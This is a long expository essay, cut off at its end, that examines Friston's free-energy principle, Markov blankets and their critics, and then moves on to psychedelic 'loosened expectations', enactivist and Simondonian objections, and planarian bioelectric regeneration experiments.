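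The term comes from work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows of influence. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that influence it), its children (those it influences), and its children's other parents. It includes the other parents because, when an effect is known, information about one cause is evidence about the others. For example, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

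Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states. Sensory states respond to the outside and affect the inside, while active states respond to the inside and affect the outside. Internal states lie inside the blanket and external states outside it, and neither influences the other directly. In a cell, on his account, the internal states are the chemistry of the interior, the sensory states are the surface of the membrane, the active states are the actin filaments beneath the membrane, and the external states are the surroundings.

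### The soup

Each of the 128 particles in Friston's simulation has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities. These quantities follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion, at a rate that differs from particle to particle. Particles affect one another only when they are less than one unit of distance apart. Each one's electrochemical state responds to the average state of its neighbours, so neighbours can synchronise. Neighbours repel each other by an inverse-square law, and a weaker force attracts those whose electrochemical states agree. The particles are also subject to friction, random noise and a pull toward the centre that keeps them together. Friston picked a third of the particles at random, which he called closed, and stopped them from influencing others electrochemically.

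Depending on the settings, the units can drift like a gas, scatter explosively or set into something like a crystal. With most settings, they fly apart, fall back and, after about 1,000 simulated seconds, settle into a cluster that keeps moving. The run he analysed lasted 2,048 seconds.

To find a blanket, he made a table of influences, *A*, recording which units had come within range of one another at least once in the last 256 seconds. He then computed a second table, *B* = *A* + *A*ᵀ + *A*ᵀ*A*, which links each unit to its parents, its children and its children's other parents. He defined the eight most heavily interconnected units in *B* as internal. The units linked to those eight were the blanket, and he sorted them into sensory and active according to whether external units influenced them. The blanket had 38 units, and the remaining 82 were external.

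The eight internal units sat close together with the blanket around them, and the active units supported the sensory ones, as a cytoskeleton supports a membrane. The closed units had drifted to the edge of the soup, and none became internal in any of his simulations. His method made this more likely, because a unit that influences nothing has no children and so has fewer links in *B*.

He then asked whether the internal units carried information about the external ones. He reduced the electrochemical activity of the eight internal units over the last 512 seconds to 32 patterns, then found the weighted sum of these patterns that best matched each external unit's movement. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time. Five of the 82 external units gave a better match than any unit did in the reversed record. He calculated that the probability of this happening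 by chance was about 0.0005. The best match was with the unit farthest from the interior, which moved suddenly at about 300 seconds.

"Predict" has a weak sense here. The patterns included internal activity from up to 16 seconds after the moment to be matched as well as before it, and Friston found the weights himself; no process in the soup did so. He established a correlation across the blanket for a few units out of 82. He compares it with Huygens's pendulum clocks, which fell into step through tiny movements of the beam they hung from. One could read the position of either pendulum from the other, but few would say that the clocks were making inferences. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* likewise argues that what Friston calls inference in the soup follows from ordinary mechanical and electrochemical interactions.

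In a last set of runs, Friston damaged the structure by closing the internal, the sensory or the active units. Each time it fell apart within 512 seconds, whereas the undamaged structure held. He took this as a sign of autopoiesis, or self-production. But units attract each other only when their electrochemical states agree, and a closed unit can no longer bring its neighbours' states into agreement with its own, so the cluster could be expected to loosen for that reason alone. He did not report closing a similar number of external units, which would have shown whether the cluster depended on the blanket in particular.

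### From persistence to the appearance of inference

Friston begins the proof by assuming that the system persists. Specifically, he assumes that it is ergodic, which here means that the share of time it spends in each state *x* settles to a fixed long-run distribution *p*(*x*). A cell does this only while it is alive, so he treats the assumption as a simplification.

Next, he describes the system's motion as a drift *f*(*x*) plus random noise, and rewrites the drift in terms of the long-run distribution:

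*f*(*x*) = (Γ + *R*) ∇ln *p*(*x*)

Here ∇ln *p* points toward states that the system occupies more often, Γ is the strength of the noise, and *R* describes circulation through states of equal probability, which is called solenoidal flow. Friston compares the combined motion to climbing a mountain by a winding path. In one dimension there is no circulation. If *f*(*x*) = −*x* and Γ = 1, the long-run distribution is a bell curve proportional to exp(−*x*²/2), and the slope of its logarithm is −*x*, which matches *f*(*x*). This step only redescribes the motion, just as one could say that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is heading for the place where it spends most of its time.

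The third step uses the blanket. Because external states do not directly influence internal and active ones, averaging over the external states does not change the drift of the internal and active states. Friston concludes that these states tend to move toward more probable combinations of the system's own internal, sensory and active states, which means that the system tends to reduce the surprise of its own states.

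Friston then interprets each internal state *λ* as standing for a guess *q* about the external states. If the guess always equals the Bayesian posterior, free energy equals surprise. He claims to show that a suitable *q* exists and that it must equal the posterior. The internal states would then "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

In an earlier version of the principle, systems that do not minimise free energy cannot last. The 2013 version reverses this, so that anything that lasts and has a blanket will appear to minimise free energy. Friston wrote that the resulting self-regulation is "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". He was therefore describing systems as if they minimised free energy, despite what the paper's title suggests.

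### The counterexamples and the replies

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, split the argument into steps and tested them on small linear systems that can be solved exactly. They found first that Friston had conflated two meanings of "blanket", neither of which implies the other. One is that inside and outside do not act on each other directly, and the other is that they are statistically independent given the present state of what lies between them.

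The thermostat example shows why once it includes time. Suppose the boiler is off and the room is at exactly 20 degrees. If it is freezing outside, the room is cooling, so it was warmer a minute ago. The thermostat's metal strip lags behind the air, so it is probably still straighter than it would be on a mild day. Knowing the weather therefore helps predict the strip's shape even when the present state of the room and the boiler is known, although the weather affects the strip only through the room.

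This effect can be calculated for three quantities that each return to zero at the same rate under equal, independent noise, where the first pushes the second and the second pushes the third, both with strength one. The first and third have a correlation of about 0.18. With the second held fixed, their correlation is about −0.04, not the zero one would expect from the influences alone. The remaining correlation is larger in an example by Biehl and colleagues with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, where every influence that Friston's scheme allows has a strength of −2/3. With the sensory and active variables, which form the blanket, held fixed, the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15. In the soup, Friston identified the blanket from a table of influences and did not check whether the internal and external units were independent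 given the units between them.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which many possible influences are absent. They admitted that early statements had not made this explicit. They also excluded circulating flow between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other, and suggested that systems with short-range forces may usually meet this condition. A later comment, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), worked out how influence and independence are related in linear and nonlinear systems once the circulating flow is specified. The blanket therefore does follow from the coupling in some systems. How many real things are among them is an empirical question, and "may usually" is a weaker claim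 than the near-inevitability that Friston asserted in 2013.

Restricting circulating flow also has drawbacks. Biehl and colleagues showed that in one later version, which ruled out more of this flow, sensory states could no longer act directly on internal states, nor active states on external ones. The four kinds of state then form a chain (external, sensory, active, internal), and it is doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" still mean anything. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) found that the central lemma, as then stated, needed an even stronger restriction, with no circulation between any two of the four kinds.

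The more serious objection from Biehl and colleagues is that the guess *q* the free-energy equations require may not exist, or may be a bad one. They found systems with a blanket in both senses for which no guess that depends only on the internal state makes the equations true. In another of their examples, such a guess exists, but its divergence from the posterior is the same everywhere and can be arbitrarily large, so the internal states' "beliefs" can be far from the truth while the equations still hold. Friston had argued that because the divergence has zero slope, it must be at its minimum, and so zero, but a constant divergence has zero slope whatever its size.

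Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered that the counterexamples concern a special form of the equations and do not violate the lemma's assumptions. By then, newer versions of the lemma had made the guess depend on the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than on the internal state itself. Biehl and colleagues accept that their critique does not apply to these versions, but they call them a different proposal. The blanket fixes the most likely internal state, so whatever that state reveals about the outside world is already in the blanket, and it is unclear why we should credit the beliefs to the interior. That complaint seems too strong to me as a general rule, since we credit a detective with her conclusions even though they contain nothing beyond the evidence and her background knowledge. It matters more whether the actual interior stays close to its most likely state, which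 it may not do in a noisy system.

### Average motion and actual motion

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, linear ones whose parts affect each other weakly. They found that an exact blanket needs special values of the couplings. Removing circulating flow between the four kinds of state requires the influences between them to be equal in both directions. This is not usually true of an animal and its surroundings, since light, for example, affects the eye far more than the eye affects light. They also considered the weaker restriction from Friston, Da Costa and Parr, but could not see how it led to free-energy minimisation.

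Even where all the conditions hold, they found a gap between the average change of a system and the change in its most likely state. Suppose that when a barometer reads 1,000 hectopascals, the weather is improving as often as it is getting worse, so the average change at that reading is zero. On a day when the barometer is falling through 1,000, one should still expect the weather to be getting worse. Free energy describes the average change, but the claim about inference depends on the change in the most likely state. In the symmetric systems that satisfy the theory's assumptions, the average change is zero to a first approximation, while the most likely external state keeps changing. In the weakly coupled case, the two agreed only when there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it.

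A defender can fall back on the weaker claim that systems minimise free energy on average, over many repetitions. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which may be true without helping much to predict what a particular animal will do next. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied on Friston's side in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. They agreed that Aguilera and colleagues had found a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of the most likely state, but thought the critics had misread how surprise and free energy relate, in particular their slopes and minima.

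### Paths instead of states

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) restates the principle in terms of paths. A path is a system's trajectory over time, and its surprise depends on how far noise pushes it away from the drift. The most likely path, called the path of least action, is the one the system would follow without noise. Internal and external paths are independent given the path of the blanket, because internal and external states do not directly influence each other, provided the noise in each part is independent. This does not require a steady state.

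The change deals with the thermostat because someone who knows the full record of the room's temperature and the boiler's activity already knows that the room was warmer a minute ago, so the weather provides no further information about the strip. In the chain of three quantities, the leftover correlation of −0.04 becomes zero. But the boundary is now a history rather than a surface at one moment.

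The reformulation's claim about inference is weaker than it looks. Friston and colleagues assume that each blanket path has a different most likely internal path, so that each of these internal paths corresponds to one posterior about the outside. They then define the guess *q* to be that posterior. This makes the divergence zero by definition, so free energy equals surprise and the most likely path minimises both. Biehl and colleagues had noted that the original lemma becomes trivially true if *q* is set equal to the posterior. The requirement on the interior is also weak. A tape recording of everything that happens at the blanket would meet it, because each history leaves a different recording. An analyst who knew the statistics of the world could work out the posterior from the tape, even though making the recording involves no inference.

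Friston and colleagues ask whether free-energy minimisation explains what the interior does or only describes it. They answer that nobody can observe the interior, only the blanket, so one can say only that it "looks as if" inference is going on. This is a clear statement of the as-if reading, but the reason given is odd, since neuroscientists record from inside brains every day and Friston's own 2013 test of the soup used the activity of its eight internal units.

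### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

None of this settles what kind of thing a Markov blanket is. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of the term, which it argues the literature conflates. A "Pearl blanket", named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the notion, is a set of variables in a scientist's model. In the weather example, the room's temperature is a Pearl blanket between the weather and the switch, but nobody would call it the switch's physical boundary. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world that separates an agent from its environment. Pearl blankets are well supported empirically but have limited philosophical use. Friston blankets could be used to settle where a mind or an organism ends, but only with strong further assumptions, which Baltieri (2021), one of the paper's four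 authors, describes as metaphysical.

*Multiscale integration* uses the concept in the realist sense when it states that a cell's Markov blanket is its outer membrane. But *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* holds that an organism's blanket need not coincide with its physical boundary. If the two can differ, a biologist who points to a membrane still has to show the statistical independence that defines a blanket.

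The soup's blanket was closer to Pearl's kind. Friston chose eight internal units and a window of 256 seconds, and he could have drawn a different boundary with five units or a longer window. He acknowledged that a system may have many blankets, since an animal's encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. His choice was not arbitrary, because the eight units did cluster together. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, argue for a continuum between the two readings, and the soup would fit somewhere along it. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, holds that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for disputes about where the mind ends. I think Bruineberg and colleagues are right that the mathematics cannot be the reason to prefer one partition to another, because it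 takes a partition as given.

### Stones, governors and strange particles

If everything that lasts and has a blanket appears to infer, then stones do too. Friston recognised this problem in 2013. He excluded candle flames, because gas streaming off the surface destroys any blanket almost at once. He said the universe probably contains uncountably many blankets, and asked whether lifelike behaviour is therefore everywhere. He tentatively answered that living things have blankets with unusually low entropy, meaning that they vary little. But a petrified stone also has low entropy, so he added that living things move among their possible states, returning to a limited number of them.

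Friston and colleagues replaced this conjecture with a classification. They call anything with a suitable blanket a particle, whatever its size. An inert particle, such as the interior of a black hole, has no active states, so nothing its interior does can be observed from outside. They argue that this blocks panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because claims about inference can apply only to active particles. Some active particles are also conservative, which means that noise in their own states is negligible. They therefore always follow the path of least action, and their actual behaviour matches their average behaviour. The most likely behaviour of such a particle looks like a compromise between reaching its typical sensations and learning about the world outside. Friston and colleagues say this behaviour looks purposeful, though they also compare part of it to a thermostat.

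On this account, only "strange" particles look like agents. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states, so it can register its own actions only through their effects on its senses. Its internal states therefore encode a posterior about its actions as well as about the world, which Friston and colleagues interpret as the particle having beliefs about what it does. In their example, an observer sees a fish hunting for food, but the fish believes that it is moving through the water in a fortunate way that brings food to its mouth, and its muscles make the belief come true.

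A stone may belong to the active kind. Suppose we divide it into an outer shell, an inner shell and a core, and consider only how heat flows. The outer shell is sensory because it exchanges heat with the air and the inner shell. The inner shell is active because it exchanges heat with the outer shell and the core but not with the air, and the definition depends only on which variables influence which. A large stone also seems to be conservative, since its random fluctuations are tiny, provided that its core registers the history of its shells distinctly enough. It does not belong to the strange kind, because the inner shell heats the core directly.

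Watt's governor fits the definition of a strange particle better than the stone does. We can treat the load on the engine as external, the speed of the spindle as sensory, the angle of the arms as internal and the steam valve as active. The load and the valve change the speed, the speed moves the arms, and the arms move the valve. If the valve is light enough not to push back on the arms, it affects them only through the engine's speed, which is the condition for strangeness. Different histories of speed also produce different histories of arm angle, as the definition requires. Friston and colleagues do not discuss the governor, and someone could object to this partition. But as far as I can see, the governor satisfies their definition, and in their terms it looks as if it had beliefs about its own valve.

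Friston and colleagues add their criterion for agency to the free-energy principle rather than deriving it. They derive that the most likely internal path of every particle minimises free energy, and then define the kinds of particle. Given the definition of a strange particle, it also follows that its internal paths minimise a free energy that covers its own actions. But the principle does not imply that a thing that lasts must be strange, or that a strange thing is an agent. Friston and colleagues add the second claim themselves when they describe hidden actions as giving a particle "apparent autonomy or agency". Adding a definition is legitimate, and this one at least specifies a condition that an experimenter could look for, which the 2013 conjecture about entropy hardly did.

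Friston and colleagues' simulations depend on further choices. In one, a program with three hypotheses about a picture (an upright face, an inverted face and a rotated face) chooses where to look next by calculating which fixation would provide the most information. Over eight eye movements, it comes to assign a high probability to the upright face. The programmers wrote that calculation into the agent, so its curiosity did not emerge from a blanket in the way that the clustering in the soup emerged from forces between units. Friston and colleagues also note that one term in the calculation, a penalty for ambiguous observations, is redundant for a conservative particle, and that modellers keep it to make their agents seek out clear evidence. Such an agent would differ from the governor in how far ahead its model predicts, on a range from reflexes to curiosity, but they say they have been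 "deliberately vague" about that timescale.

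## The brain under psychedelics and organisms that change their own norms

People can acquire new preferences, unlike Watt's governor or the particles in Friston's soup. Some report a change of outlook within a day of taking LSD or psilocybin, a drug found in certain mushrooms. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) attributes such changes to a temporary loosening of the brain's most general expectations. Critics reply that a living thing can change what it can do and what counts as success for it. They think the free-energy principle cannot accommodate this because it takes the range of possible states as given.

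### Loosened expectations

In the model, the brain is a hierarchy that works by predictive coding. Each level sends predictions to the level below, which sends back its prediction error, the part of its activity that the prediction missed. The higher level then revises its estimate by an amount that depends on the precisions, the same weights as in the governor's equations.

In the simplest case, the new estimate is an average of expectation and evidence, each weighted by its precision. Suppose a woman with depression expects an evening with friends to rate 0 on a pleasantness scale, and her experience rates 3. If her expectation has a precision of 9 and her experience a precision of 1, her new estimate is (9 × 0 + 1 × 3)/10, or 0.3, so she hardly learns from the evening. If a drug lowers the precision of her expectation to 1, the estimate rises to 1.5.

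Carhart-Harris and Friston propose that psychedelics have this effect mainly at the top of the hierarchy, where they locate beliefs about the self. The drugs activate the serotonin 2A receptor, which is common on the cortex's deep pyramidal cells and densest in high-level areas. These cells are thought to encode expectations. Activation makes them more excitable, and so more responsive to error signals from lower levels. This would explain why walls can seem to breathe. Normally, a confident assumption that walls don't move suppresses stray signals of motion. When that assumption weakens, the signals reach awareness.

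They picture the brain's possible states as a landscape in which height represents free energy and valleys represent established beliefs. The drug flattens the landscape, so the brain moves more freely between states. As it wears off, the valleys deepen again, perhaps in different places. They compare this to annealing, in which a metalworker heats a metal and lets it cool into a more stable arrangement.

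One could also "relax" the governor's expectation by lowering the precision *π*₂ in its model, but no part of the governor corresponds to that number. In the brain, physiologists can look for precision in the excitability of a particular type of cell, and they can block the receptor, which greatly weakens the drugs' effects. This shows that the receptor matters, but not that the cells encode precision. Perception provides some evidence too. On psilocybin, people are less inclined to see the illusory triangle that certain arrangements of shapes suggest, and when each eye sees a different image, they more often report a mixture of the two. *Pattern breaking* (2023) adds several studies that found weaker signalling from higher to lower levels. *Uncovering Psychedelics* (2025) calls the evidence preliminary and notes that most of it comes from brain scans.

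Some of this evidence is a weaker test than it appears. LSD reduces the brain's response to an odd tone in a series of identical ones. Carhart-Harris and Friston attribute this to weaker expectations about the series, which make the odd tone less surprising. But in their model, prediction errors also travel up the hierarchy more freely under the drug, so they could have explained a larger response as well.

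### Did the drugs breach the principle?

Friston's principle is that organisms keep their average surprise low, and average surprise is an entropy. Psychedelics raise the entropy of brain activity, yet they seem to benefit patients. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) see this as a paradox. They quote Carhart-Harris and Friston as writing that the drugs appear to "temporarily breach the free energy principle".

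The paradox depends on treating the entropy of brain activity and free energy as the same quantity. Carhart-Harris and Friston point out that this entropy measures how much the activity varies over time, whereas free energy concerns the uncertainty of the beliefs that the activity encodes. Loosening an expectation can even reduce surprise. If both precisions belong to bell curves, the woman's evening has a surprise of about 5.0 under her firm expectation and 3.5 under the loose one. For a duller evening that rates 1, surprise is 1.4 under the firm expectation and 1.5 under the loose one. Loosening therefore raises surprise slightly when the expectation is nearly right and lowers it a lot when the expectation is badly wrong.

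It would also be strange if psychedelics made the brain violate the free-energy principle, since the principle is supposed to cover anything that lasts and people survive these drugs. But Carhart-Harris and Friston make it easy to think that this happens. They write that dying systems do not obey the principle, call a dying brain the epitome of an entropic one, and say that after the drug wears off the brain returns to its "default regimen of efficient free-energy minimization".

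Chollat-Namy and Montévil have a better argument against the theory's explanation of the benefit. Carhart-Harris and Friston hold that the brain also minimises free energy by revising its models. In Bayesian model selection, it picks the best of several candidates. In Bayesian model reduction, it removes unneeded parameters. This requires no new data and may be what happens in a sudden insight. Chollat-Namy and Montévil object that these methods, like annealing, only search among possibilities specified beforehand. They are clearly right about model reduction, because removing parameters from a model can only produce special cases of it.

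Chollat-Namy and Montévil argue that biology has no fixed phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. The next throw of a die is unpredictable, but anyone can list the six outcomes. Living things, they say, produce new functions that nobody could have listed in advance, and they call such changes "unprestatable". In some physical theories, the number of particles can vary, but each new particle is of a kind the theory already describes.

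The psychedelic case does not clearly show an unprestatable change. A new connection between two neurons is a connection strength that has risen from zero, so a list of all possible connections already includes it. Chollat-Namy and Montévil also mention the growth of new neurons, which would lengthen the list, but apparently only by adding entries of the same kind, as an extra particle does in physics. They could answer that each neuron gets its role from the history of one particular organism, so no two neurons are equivalent. But that is a premise of their own theory of organisms, not a finding of the drug studies, and they acknowledge that the free-energy principle contradicts that theory from the outset.

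They also argue that explaining exploration by a higher level of minimisation leads to a regress. If the brain tolerates disorder at one level because this is expected to improve learning at a higher one, it explores only what is useful by the higher level's standard. Loosening that standard would require another level above it, and so on. They conclude that a system guided only by free energy will shut itself off from the unexpected. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent that seeks informative observations will sometimes learn things it did not anticipate. The regress can also stop at a top level that evolution has fixed, though the organism could then never revise that level's standard.

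### Persistence and self-production

In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) object on behalf of enaction, which grew out of Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis and explains mind in terms of an organism's activity in its world. Their objection relies on a distinction between a system's structure (its actual components and the relations between them) and its organisation (the set of relations that makes it a member of a class). A puppy's structure changes as it grows old, but it keeps its organisation as a living thing. A system has autopoietic organisation if its processes continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them, and in doing so set the system apart from its surroundings.

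Friston presented the persistence of his simulated cluster as a sign of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that a crystal also organises itself and persists, but does not keep regenerating the processes that formed it. Stable statistics are therefore not enough for self-production. They are not necessary either, since a caterpillar keeps producing itself while it turns into a butterfly, although most of the statistics of its body and behaviour change. The theory also assumes a Markov blanket, whereas a cell has to make its own membrane.

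Di Paolo and colleagues find a deeper incompatibility in the assumption of a steady state, in which the probability of the system being in each of its states stays the same. On the enactive view, an organism heading toward death saves itself by changing the conditions that govern its behaviour, which changes these probabilities. An infant who learns to walk does not go back to the pattern of muscle movements used in crawling, and a model of crawling cannot by itself generate the pattern used in walking.

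This argument is too quick, because Ashby's homeostat also changed its own connections when a needle strayed too far, yet the whole machine, including the part that did the rewiring, followed one fixed set of rules. Whether a change counts as a change in a parameter or in a variable often depends on how much of the system the description includes. The argument is harder to answer if nobody can specify in advance which variables to include.

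Di Paolo and colleagues anticipate three defences:

- The philosopher Andy Clark suggested treating a whole life cycle as one strategy for minimising free energy. If the steady state covers a lifetime, they reply, a person must switch between activities with fixed frequencies. Every activity is then statistically routine, which cannot be true of learning to drive.
- A defender might assume a steady state only within each phase of life, without fixing the phases in advance. The principle would then say nothing about the transitions, including which norms guide the organism through them.
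- A defender might call the steady state an idealisation. They compare this to a theory that assumes the Earth is flat. It works well over short distances, but it cannot say where it stops working.

They do not claim to have proved that the two approaches can never be reconciled, and they accept that free-energy models may be useful tools in particular cases.

### Parts that do not last

The philosopher Kathryn Nave looks for the difference between organisms and machines in what they are made of. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) describes the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and can order a hydroelectric plant to release water before a surge. The centre runs on electricity from the grid, so it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its wires and transistors stay intact, and it can resume work when the power returns.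 A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, fall apart unless its metabolism keeps replacing them, and they make that metabolism possible.

Nave concludes that Friston's framework treats an organism as a machine with unchanging parts and rules. Organisms depend on replacing their parts and changing what they can do, so no equation could specify their possible trajectories in advance. Her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), criticises the free-energy framework, which New Books Network describes as an extension of the cybernetic tradition.

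Replacing parts does not by itself show that organisms lack invariant states. A human body stays near 37 °C for decades while its cells die and are replaced, and a model of its temperature need not track any particular cell. Not every organism needs constant activity either, since bacterial spores can survive for years with almost no metabolism. Nave's claim about unlisted possibilities, which she shares with Chollat-Namy and Montévil, is stronger.

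Nave also thinks the enactive definition of autonomy is too weak, because the processes in the Earth's water cycle depend on one another, yet we do not consider it an agent. She prefers closure of constraints, a definition that Montévil helped develop. A constraint is a relatively stable structure, such as a membrane, that channels a process. In an organism, each constraint channels a process that maintains another constraint, and the chain leads back to the first. This gives her a reason to say that a bacterium acts for its own existence, but it doesn't yet explain how an organism could come to value anything else.

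### Simondon and the critics

Simondon also contrasted organisms with crystals. Chollat-Namy and Montévil's claim that living things set their own ends and can change them resembles what Simondon called conversion.

Di Paolo and colleagues think an organism keeps its autopoietic organisation for as long as it lives, whereas Simondon thinks a living individual is always still being formed. Nave, who denies that organisms have any invariant form, is closer to Simondon. Simondon took the concept of metastability from physics, but Chollat-Namy and Montévil doubt that the methods of physics carry over to biology. They borrow the word "entropy" to describe organisms while denying that the quantity is generally defined in biology.

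Annealing partly resembles metastability. A system in a shallow valley is metastable if a deeper valley lies beyond a ridge. But annealing is meant to bring a system to a deep valley and keep it there, and for Simondon a system that has settled in the deepest valley has no potential left. Carhart-Harris and Friston come closer to his idea when they discuss criticality, a condition on the border between order and disorder. They say that the brain tends towards order in ordinary waking life, and that psychedelics bring it nearer to the border.

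### The free-energy reply

A free-energy theorist can reply that models are not fixed. A learner can adjust a model's parameters, add a hidden cause when the existing ones predict badly, or replace the model with a better one. A program needs some rule for proposing new causes, and that rule defines a space of possibilities, but a finite rule can define an infinite space. The grammar of English, for example, covers sentences that nobody has thought of. Chollat-Namy and Montévil would need to show that no such rule covers biological change, and their examples do not show this.

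A system with fixed rules does not have to return to familiar states. Suppose that a quantity loses half its value at every step and then receives a random push with a variance of 1. Its variance settles at 4/3, so it has a steady state. If it keeps its whole value instead, the rule is just as fixed, but its variance grows by 1 at every step and the quantity wanders without limit. Friston's later formulation in terms of paths allows for this because it does not require a steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues had said that a version without that requirement might change their verdict. Their objection to steady states therefore applies to the older versions, although the path formulation still needs a given set of variables. Di Paolo and colleagues also note that in 2019 Friston himself regarded structures whose material is in constant flux as an unsolved problem for the theory.

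Another defence is that the fixed space belongs to the scientist's model. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, discuss the charge that the theory confuses a model with the thing it models. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) states that an object that conforms to the principle need not literally perform inference, and calls the inference "a useful explanatory fiction". This answers the objection that the theory claims organisms contain a complete list of their own possibilities. But it weakens the first reply, because if the model is only the scientist's, then when an organism changes its ways, perhaps only the scientist revises a model.

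### Revising a model and revising a norm

Even if the brain contains a model and revises it, it may not be revising a norm. Active inference represents a preference as an expectation, so changing a preference formally changes the model. The difficulty is that the theory judges such changes by whether they make observations less surprising.

The householder in the earlier example has a model that gives warm rooms a probability of 0.8. Her boiler breaks, nobody can mend it, and seven in ten thermometer readings are low. Her average surprise under this model is about 1.03. A model that gives cold rooms a probability of 0.8 lowers it to 0.61. By the theory's standard, she should adopt the second model and so come to prefer the cold. Some people do resign themselves like this, but most would still want a working boiler. A modeller can prevent the change by keeping the evidence from altering the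 preference, but then something other than surprise has to determine when the preference changes.

A defender could say that a person revises lesser preferences to serve a higher one. She might accept a cold house to save money for her children. This plausibly explains many changes of mind, but it leaves the higher preference unchanged. One can test whether a change is of this kind by asking whether she would have endorsed it beforehand, by her own standards, if she had known the relevant facts. If so, she has revised her model of how to get what she wanted; otherwise, she may have revised the norm.

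Reports from psychedelic therapy seem to include both kinds of change. Carhart-Harris and Friston cite a study in which patients with depression predicted events in their own lives more accurately after psilocybin, which means their models had improved. Another person came away convinced that love was the only thing that mattered, which could not be checked against later events. Carhart-Harris and Friston suppose that such transformations are mainly "epistemic", or changes in what a person knows or how she sees things. That describes the better predictions well but leaves out changes in what someone cares about.

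The critics do somewhat better here because they recognise that norms can change, but they explain little about how. Di Paolo and colleagues say that a potter acquires new norms by working with different kinds of clay. But a potter who already wanted to make good pots may have learned only what each clay requires.

Simondon's slave is a harder case for the free-energy principle. A slave who comes to expect bondage will find each day less surprising, and revolting would make his future far less predictable. The theory can describe the revolt by assuming he has a deeper expectation of freedom. But if the only evidence for that expectation is the revolt itself, the expectation does not explain why he revolted.

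## Flatworms whose body plan can be rewritten

Simondon held that a machine keeps the ends its maker gave it, while a living being can change its own. Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle of a worm normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Levin's group at Tufts University showed that a few days in a drug solution can make it grow a head at both ends. When they later cut off both heads in plain water, two heads grew back, and this continued for months. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, describes the worm's cells as a collective that remembers the correct anatomy and works toward it. A critic can answer that the experimenters changed the worm's goal from outside, as a person resets a thermostat.

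### What the experiments found

Living cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, with the inside usually negative. Channels called gap junctions connect neighbouring cells and let ions pass between them, so the voltage of one cell affects the next. Nerve cells use this machinery to signal within milliseconds, while in developing tissue the voltage changes over minutes or hours.

Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone. Within half an hour they put the trunks in water containing octanol, which blocks gap junctions and so divides the tissue into smaller regions, each with its own voltage. After three days they moved the trunks to spring water. When they examined the worms on day 21, about a quarter had two heads. The others looked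 normal, apart from about 3% that had grown into eyeless shapes.

Octanol also changed the worms that looked normal after treatment. When Levin's group cut these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first operation, 23% grew two heads. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, and untreated pieces of this size never grow two heads. The group had at first assumed, as biologists usually do, that the treatment had failed to affect the normal-looking worms. Durant and colleagues call these worms cryptic, because only a cut reveals the change.

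About a quarter of the normal-looking worms convert after each cut. If the experimenters follow one trunk from each worm, about 75 of 100 treated trunks will look normal after the first regeneration, 56 after the second and 42 after the third. Nobody can tell in advance which ones will convert. Even two neighbouring pieces of the same worm, treated identically, could regenerate differently.

The group searched the cryptic worms for a hidden difference. Several genes typical of heads, a gene typical of tails and the distribution of dividing stem cells all looked normal. However, some of these comparisons used only five worms, and a gene not yet linked to heads could still differ. A voltage-sensitive dye did show a difference. In a normal worm, the head cells are depolarised (less negative inside) compared with the tail cells. In cryptic worms, the tail was depolarised too. The dye shows only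 the outermost cell layers. The measurements also focused on cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads, so they do not establish whether every cryptic worm has this pattern or only those that will grow two heads.

Changing the voltage gave stronger evidence. The drug SCH-28080 blocks an ion pump and makes the insides of planarian cells more negative. Experimenters cut two-headed worms and treated them with the drug. About a third grew back with one head and stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. Cryptic worms given the drug almost never grew a second head. An earlier review, *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, describes worms that had never had octanol, in which a treatment that depolarised the tissue produced two heads and SCH-28080 produced none. Voltage is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of growing a head,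 but it may not be the only factor, since most two-headed worms did not return to normal.

| Worms cut | Treatment after cutting | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol, then water | 25% two heads, 72% looked normal | 593 |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% two heads | 100 |
| Cryptic | Water | 23% two heads, 77% looked normal | 155 |
| Cryptic | Octanol again | 24.5% two heads, 75% looked normal | 439 |
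| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% one head | 102 |
| Cryptic | SCH-28080 | 1% two heads | 100 |

### A new target or a lost one

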